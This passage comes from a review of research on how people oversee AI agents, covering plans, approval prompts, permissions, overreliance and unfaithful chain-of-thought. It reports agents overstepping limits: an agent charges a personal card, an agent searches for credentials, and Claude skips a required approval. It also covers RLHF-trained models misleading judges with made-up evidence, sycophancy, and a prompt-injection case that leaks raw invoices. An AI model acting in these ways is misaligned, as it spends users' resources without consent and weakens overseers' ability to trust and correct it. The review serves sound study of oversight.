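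Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat interface on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa significantly easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session passively reading output and 15% working on it, compared with 54% and 3% with chat. They edited 28 of the 86 plan steps.

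None of these measures counts errors, so the study shows that people used and liked the controls, but not that their research was more accurate. The chat interface lacked both the editable plan and the editable results, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat tool with an editable plan would have been a strong alternative to test against.

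Participants' reasons for using the controls often involved cost, learning or authorship. One ran the steps one at a time to avoid paying to repeat later steps after an early mistake. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and one said the structured plan made them think more carefully about what to look for. Most participants had given every step to the agent in the lab, but the seven kept more for themselves in their own projects, including developing arguments, reading papers closely and working out what was new about an idea. Another participant said the division of work would depend on the stage of a project, with the agent doing more in the early exploration. These seven had volunteered to use the tool again, so they probably liked it more than most people would.

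Magentic-UI also lets users edit the plan before the agent starts and while it works. Its developers tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person, it answered 51.9% correctly. With a simulated user that was simply a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

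The simulated user guided the agent, but it also answered the question itself when the agent produced no final answer. The user with extra information did so on 18% of the questions, while the agent asked it for help on only 10%. Those substitute answers could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The test shows that a well-informed helper improves the results, but not how much of the improvement came from a better plan.

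In a separate study, 12 people ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Many edited the plans before starting, usually to add personal preferences, the part of a plan an agent is least able to guess. Several found that the agent followed their plans faithfully, but three complained that it hadn't incorporated their changes. The developers also observed that the agent often did more in a step than the description mentioned. A user who approves a plan therefore hasn't seen or approved every action the agent will take under it.

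### When there is too much to see

If the plan doesn't reveal everything, a system can show its actions. Magentic-UI showed screenshots and a history that users could expand level by level, but many participants still found long histories overwhelming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) later studied the same agent's histories and found them wordy and slow to check. The study's 12 participants missed small errors with large effects.

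Better presentation may not solve this either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews research on how people read such histories, including work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues on an interface designed to help people find errors. The interface raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, which could be worse than no improvement if it leads them to stop looking sooner.

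A shorter display could concentrate on the events that users care about. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that in future they would more closely watch the outside software an agent installs, the resources it opens, its intermediate steps and its logs. Most of these concern how the agent does its work, and the user can judge them without following its thinking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test for monitors that would help select which events to show. A monitor has to find the consequential choices that a long-running agent didn't bring to the user's attention, and then locate evidence that the user can check.

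### Is the displayed reasoning a true account?

Many systems also display a written account of their reasoning, usually drawn from the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful to the extent that the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. The interface may not display the whole chain of thought, so even when the text is faithful, the user may not see every step.

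Researchers can't easily read a model's underlying process, so they change something and check whether its stated reasoning and answer respond as they should. In an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues, summarised in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the prompts contained a bias, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. The bias influenced the models' answers, but a user reading their stated reasoning would have found an argument for the answer and no mention of the bias.

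In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. Models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models of the time produced less faithful reasoning than the smaller ones.

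Models trained specifically to reason seem to do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether models described how cues placed in multiple-choice questions influenced their answers. Three reasoning models did so much more reliably than any of the ordinary models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans caution that the tasks were artificial and measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

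*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely so. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Someone who saw only one of the arguments could find it sound.

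Written reasoning can also mislead by leaving something out. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work on "monitorability", which showed that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel and truthfully cites the price and location, but doesn't mention that it considered only the sponsored results at the top of the page. The user still can't tell how it chose. The paper also reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so a user can't assume that a model's explanations will be reliable on a new task because they were reliable on the last one.

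Displayed reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the reasoning shows that the agent is about to take an aquarium price from a blog, the user has a good reason to step in. But the user can't conclude that the agent used only the official site just because the reasoning mentions no other source. A list of visited pages is better evidence of whether the agent kept to limits on how it does the task, provided that the surrounding software records the list, not the model. Even then, the list can show that the agent opened the official site but not that the price came from there.

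## When should an agent stop and get the user's approval?

An agent should stop and get the user's approval before taking a step that goes beyond what the user has authorised, especially if the step is costly or hard to undo. Reviewing a record of its actions afterwards is too late if it has already spent the user's money or deleted a file. The agent should also stop when it reaches a choice that depends on the user's preferences. Many products take a cruder approach and ask for approval of one action after another. People approve nearly all of these requests, and in experiments they approved many that they had good reason to refuse.

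### Knowing what the user wants and having permission

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company account, but the account has expired. The user's personal card is saved on the booking page, so the agent charges that instead and reports only that the flight is booked.

The agent was right that the user wanted the flight, but it didn't have permission to decide who would pay. Long and Chilton therefore distinguish uncertainty about the task from the limits on what an agent may decide. Better guesses about the user's wishes reduce the uncertainty but don't give the agent more authority. Under Horvitz's expected-value rule, an agent could act if it was confident enough that the user would agree, but predicting the user's agreement is not the same as getting their consent.

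Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. It gives examples from the company's incident log for Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the agent was, or should have been, unsure both what the user wanted and whether it had the authority to do it.

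Having access to a resource doesn't settle whether an agent needs approval to use it either. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. Agents also look for another way to complete a task when a user refuses permission. This persistence is useful when a web page fails to load, but it also led the booking agent to use the personal card.

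Some limits have to apply even when the user wants otherwise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with different goals and can't let any one of them decide what it may do.

### Five ways to arrange permission

The most direct arrangement is for the user to approve each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several variants, in which the user can edit an action before approving it, attach comments, or approve a whole plan at once. In the flight example, if the prompt had read only "Submit payment?", the user could have approved it without learning that the card had changed.

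Standing rules let the user decide in advance what the agent may always do, must ask about first, or must never do. The agent then has to ask less often, but the user has to foresee the situation, and few people would write a rule about an expired company account. Long and Chilton point out that a rule can also form by accident. Suppose the user says, "Use my personal card this time." If the agent proposes the same card for the next trip and the user accepts because it is convenient, using that card gradually becomes routine, and the user keeps lending money to the employer. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent should offer to switch back once the company account works again.

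A third option is to set limits by type of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user for approval. It sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they could do. Requiring approval for every charge would have stopped the booking agent before it paid, though the user would still have needed to see which card it was about to use.

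An agent can also work without interruption until it reaches a choice the user might have a preference about. Or it can finish the job and let the user review the result, which works best when the user can still undo what the agent did.

### Who enforces the rule

Whether an agent follows a rule may depend entirely on a model interpreting it correctly, or separate software may block actions that break it. Michael and Roesner examined this difference in 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which they tested in May and June 2026. Some systems appear in more than one row of the table.

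| What enforces the user's permissions | Research proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, without AI | 12 | Claude |
| The user, by deciding each time | 3 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat |
| An AI model that judges each action | 3 | Claude, Codex |
| Checking code written by an AI model | 4 | None |
| Outside tool providers | 1 | None |
| Nothing beyond the agent's own compliance | 1 | Claude Cowork |

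Ordinary code applies a rule the same way every time, whatever the agent says. But someone has to state the rule exactly, which is difficult for a limit such as "only what the trip requires". An AI reviewer can interpret such a limit but may get it wrong. None of the 21 proposals fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or very little control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and could open Gmail there without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke an existing session's access to a folder. They could only observe these closed products from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

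In one test, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. A user could see the setting and find the draft afterwards, but the only sign that the system had decided to skip approval was an entry in the browser's technical log, which few users would open. When asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request, so it had treated evidence of what the user wanted as authorisation. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An email draft does little harm, but the user had no setting that reliably made Claude ask first.

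### Finding a choice that belongs to the user

An agent could avoid most prompts by pausing only when the user has a real choice to make, if it could recognise those choices. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent designed to do this for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch the screen to see which options an agent passes over.

In an initial study, four blind or low-vision people used an ordinary browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had correctly completed only 189. In 182 of the other cases, the request had left out a detail or several options fitted it, and the agent went ahead without asking. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that their flavours and ratings differed. In interviews, participants said they had almost never realised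 there were other options.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, which runs on GPT-4o and makes a series of checks at each step:

1. It identifies actions that it needs to take before it can judge the options, such as sorting products by price, and does those first.
2. It asks itself whether several options fit the request or whether the request lacks an important detail. It answers from the request, the current page and its earlier actions.
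3. If it finds a choice and has enough information to describe the options, it pauses and shows the user a form. If it needs more information, it collects that first. If it finds no choice, it carries on.

For the sparkling water, Morae would sort the products, detect the tie, collect the flavours and ratings, and then ask the user. The order matters because versions without the first step often paused before they had anything useful to show.

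On 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae made about 70% of the necessary pauses, and about 60% of its pauses were correct. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, scored about 59% on both measures. Morae succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that needed a pause (66% against 51%) but less often on those that didn't (45% against 56%). Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 55% for Morae and 53% for Operator.

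In a separate study, ten blind or low-vision people used Morae, Operator and the original agent. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the original. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0, compared with 3.0 and 1.9), but the average time was longer (129 seconds, compared with 87 and 56). All ten preferred Morae, though one wanted to set how often it paused. The pauses may not account for all of the improvement, because Morae also gave audio feedback, while Operator showed its work as streamed images that a screen reader couldn't read.

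Morae checks for uncertainty about preferences, but an agent also needs to check whether it has permission to act. When the company account expired, only one working payment method may have been left, so a check for several suitable options could have found no reason to ask the user, even if the agent lacked permission to use that method.

### What people do with approval prompts

Most figures on everyday use come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They may have rejected plans more often because they read them more closely, or because the plans contained more to object to.

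Planting dangerous commands is a more informative test of whether users check what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people get used to approving, but it may also reflect that people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic used the results to support its decision to replace prompts with automated review.

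Users also turn approval prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action. That may be partly true, but users who have turned off prompts have to interrupt to stop an action. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with permission. In 17% of them, for example, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

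*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, users had seen a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the file contains. The reports show that some users who read the prompts still lacked the information they needed, but they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

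People who review work afterwards may also start approving it out of habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers commented less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

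### Fewer prompts or better ones

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign in a short experiment that people are more careful when they get fewer approval prompts. Such an effect would be plausible if frequent prompts make people approve out of habit. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Their assigned task required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

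People in one group had to allow or deny every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in the third group set standing rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Decided on every action | AI reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
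| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants with standing rules blocked significantly fewer extra actions than those who decided on every action, but their difference from the AI reviewer was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the extra actions. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, much as answering questions seemed to make people check less in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the standing-rules group, so the comparison isn't fully random. The sessions, at about 11 minutes, were too short to show what happens after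 months of prompts.

Someone who approves travel insurance has authorised it and may be glad to have it, so not every approval was a mistake. Even among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require. The blocking rates therefore measure how closely people kept to the original task, not how well they protected their own interests.

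The information in an approval prompt may matter as much as how often prompts appear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so the user can't tell from a prompt about this one action that anything is wrong.

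They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with 20 people using each kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
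| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance. Stating the combined effect also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the fuller prompts. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users do.

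An agent can't ask this way about every action because it would take too long. At the median times, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes, and 100 of the most informative ones about 55. The most informative prompt is practical for a few consequential actions, but the rest then have to be handled another way.

Companies increasingly use an AI reviewer for that. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted. Anthropic says its own reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but, like the booking agent, had difficulty telling a request from authorisation, and wrongly took something the user had said as permission.

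Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's figures, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it can resist hidden instructions. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support to such hard limits. When they let their monitoring software block actions instead of only informing the user, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For the flight, a hard limit could simply be to give the agent no access to the personal card, so that it would have to go back to the user when the company account failed.

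## Can users tell whether the result is what they wanted?

Users notice many obvious faults in a result but miss a large share of the subtle ones, even when they have relevant experience and know there may be errors. Their sense of how much a system has helped them is also unreliable. In one trial, software developers thought AI tools had saved them a fifth of their time when the tools had slowed them down. Approval prompts don't solve this, because an agent can stay within every limit the user has set and still return a wrong answer.

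### Why checking can be harder than asking

Someone who asks for a picture of a cowboy in a space suit can see almost immediately whether the picture contains one. An equally short request for a TODO app may produce hundreds of lines of code, which are harder to check. Terry and colleagues therefore think image generators have less need of special checking aids. But a picture can also be hard to judge if the user asked for a blend of two painters' styles and doesn't know both painters well.

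A system can write a report faster than its user can read it, which makes the result hard to check. Users may also lack the expertise to judge the result, since people often delegate a job because they can't do it themselves. Even experts can be unable to verify a result. Terry and colleagues mention a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After four years of work, a panel of 12 referees concluded that they couldn't certify it.

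Wording can mislead people too. A colleague's confused explanation is a useful warning of a mistake, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long.

Requirements the user never stated cause trouble again at this stage. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, describe three imaginary analysts who want to know how many different products bought in November were later returned. Two of them do the analysis themselves and find that the answer is two. The third asks an AI assistant how many "items" were returned and gets five, because the assistant counts units instead of products. He reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts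 the answer. The explanation also says "items", which he can still take to mean products.

### How analysts check an AI's work

Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts, all from one large software company, check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Eight of the ten main analyses contained an error. For example, the assistant had calculated percentages from the wrong totals in one and counted bookings instead of flights in another. The analysts could see the assistant's explanation and code, the original data and the tables it had produced along the way.

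The analysts often started by checking what the AI had done, and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it catches some errors better than others. A wrong total is visible in the steps. In the Nivea task that Kazemitabaar and colleagues also used, the assistant missed the products listed under "Nivea Men". A plan to select the Nivea products, sort them by rating and take the first five sounds correct, so an analyst who reads it has no particular reason to check the table for other spellings of the brand.

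Gu and colleagues aimed to describe how people check, not to measure how often they succeed. The conditions also encouraged careful work, since participants had practised on an analysis with an error in it, knew their job was to find mistakes, and were not hurried. But they were checking unfamiliar data for an imaginary intern, and might have spotted some errors sooner in their own data.

### Measuring overreliance

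Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. To measure either, researchers need to know which outputs were right and what the user did with each one.

Suppose that two users each receive 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Overall acceptance |
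|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Second user | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The first user makes no mistakes. The second accepts every wrong output and rejects a quarter of the right ones, yet both have the same acceptance rate. In general, if *q* is the share of outputs that are right, *o* the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts and *u* the share of right outputs that the user rejects, then

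acceptance rate = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*o*.

Many combinations of *q*, *o* and *u* give the same acceptance rate, so a rising rate could mean that the system has improved, that users have stopped checking, or both. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers also need to measure both *o* and *u*, because someone who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero.

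In everyday use, nobody has a list of which outputs are wrong, so to measure overreliance researchers have to plant errors or use questions with known answers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong, and it applies less to tasks such as planning a holiday or writing a speech.

### What happens when approval is the training target

Overreliance may also depend on how developers train a model. Training on human feedback usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's judgements and scores the main model's answers. Developers want correct answers, but training rewards answers that the reward model predicts people will approve. If confident arguments easily persuade people, the reward model can learn to give those arguments higher scores, and the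 main model can raise its score by producing them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers used these tests as an automatic stand-in for human approval because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

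Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
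| Judgements that were mistaken, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row is the overreliance rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up doing slightly worse than chance.

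Less effort doesn't seem to explain the increase. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the original model's program often failed the first test a student tried.

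In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the question task. The training software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the main model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models didn't see the stories at all, so they couldn't check answers against them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, almost every time.

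They then repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. This is good evidence that RLHF can make a model more accurate on this task when the necessary information is available. However, they didn't repeat the part with human judges, so they can't say whether people would accept more or fewer of the new model's remaining errors.

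It is also unclear how much of the original result came from the missing text. When the critics kept the newer model but restored that text, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They take this to mean that "reward hacking", a form of specification gaming that they define here as rising reward with falling accuracy, had disappeared. But that definition excludes roughly what Wen, Zhong and colleagues had reported, which was a model that became more persuasive but no more accurate.

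In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team replies that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read long sources. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning that texts were cut or that the reward model did not see the story, so its question-answering results are a poor guide to how ordinary RLHF affects users.

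The programming result is more reliable, although the software also cut short about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. But the result comes from 10 students and a reward based on two easy tests rather than on people's approval. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that training a model to pass shallow checks can make its mistakes harder to find with such checks.

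### When people feel faster than they are

People can also misjudge how much a system helps them, even when they judge its output carefully. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for about five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

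The researchers defined the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers expected an *S* of −24%, and after the study they put it at −20%. The measured value was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts did no better, since economists had predicted −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%.

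The developers had a fair sense of how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it, and the measured times came from their own records for each task. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output or doing nothing on screen. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

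The trial had few participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues say the results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

Newer tools have probably changed the result. METR's second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially.

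That may well be true, but the evidence for it comes largely from the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how large. The slowdown of early 2025 shouldn't be used to describe current tools, but the developers' mistaken impression is still relevant, because people using newer tools still don't see how long a task would have taken without them.

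An individual's impression can also leave out other people's work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes activity data on 22,000 developers collected by the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data are observational, and developers who write more code will naturally create more bugs, but higher output doesn't explain the rise in incidents per proposed change.

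### Do people with AI outperform the better of the two?

If users could reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, a person working with an AI should usually be at least as accurate as the AI alone, because the person could accept every right output and try to fix the rest. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, such pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The difference in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Pairs did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

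A person working with an AI can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI. Suppose the person is right 70 times in 100 and the AI 90 times. If the person wrongly overrules 18 of the AI's right answers and corrects 5 of its 10 wrong ones, they get 77 right together. That is better than 70, but the person would have got 90 right by accepting every answer. Most of the loss in this example comes from underreliance.

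Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis weren't generative, so on its own it provides little evidence about chatbots or agents. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated it to cover only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The age of the systems in the first analysis therefore doesn't explain its main result.

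Only 171 of the comparisons in the update support that second figure, since most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest agents are probably scarce in the data. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, though a second AI agent audited more. The averages combine experiments with very different results. These experiments measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a pair that scored worse may have been slower rather than worse at spotting errors. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments.

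### What satisfaction ratings measure

A satisfaction rating records how the user felt about the result and the process of getting it. For some requests, those feelings are most of what matters. If a user asks an AI to write a toast for Taylor and loves it, the rating is better evidence than any checklist that the toast is what they wanted, because it can reflect preferences the user never put into words. In PersonaCUABench, for example, simulated users were sometimes unhappy with results that met every listed requirement.

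When a user gives a payroll calculation a top rating, this shows only that they were pleased and probably found nothing wrong in whatever checking they did. The rating doesn't reflect an error they haven't noticed, or the time a colleague will spend correcting it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, the people who answered questions were more satisfied and also accepted more faulty responses.

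Ratings become less informative when a company trains its models to raise them. One known effect is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. In one procedure the paper analyses, a system drafts *N* answers and returns the one with the highest predicted approval. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of drafts agree with the user's mistake and that an agreeing draft always scores higher than one that corrects it. With one draft, the chance of a sycophantic answer is 30%; with ten, it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real preferences are less one-sided, so the effect would be smaller, but even a modest preference for agreement has more effect as the system selects harder for approval.

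People do seem to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers in a set of Anthropic's training data tended to favour those that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues criticise the RLHF experiment but accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their own users.

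## What helps users check and understand the output?

Users catch more mistakes when an aid makes the mistakes easy to see, but explanations in words often make people more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. A useful aid should help people reject wrong outputs and still accept right ones. People's opinion of an aid is a poor guide to whether it does this, because they sometimes like aids that don't make them more accurate.

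### How explanations can raise agreement with wrong answers

Explanations should help people catch an AI's mistakes if wrong answers usually come with bad arguments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with about 100 people per condition. They either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% accurate on the LSAT questions, about the same as people working alone.

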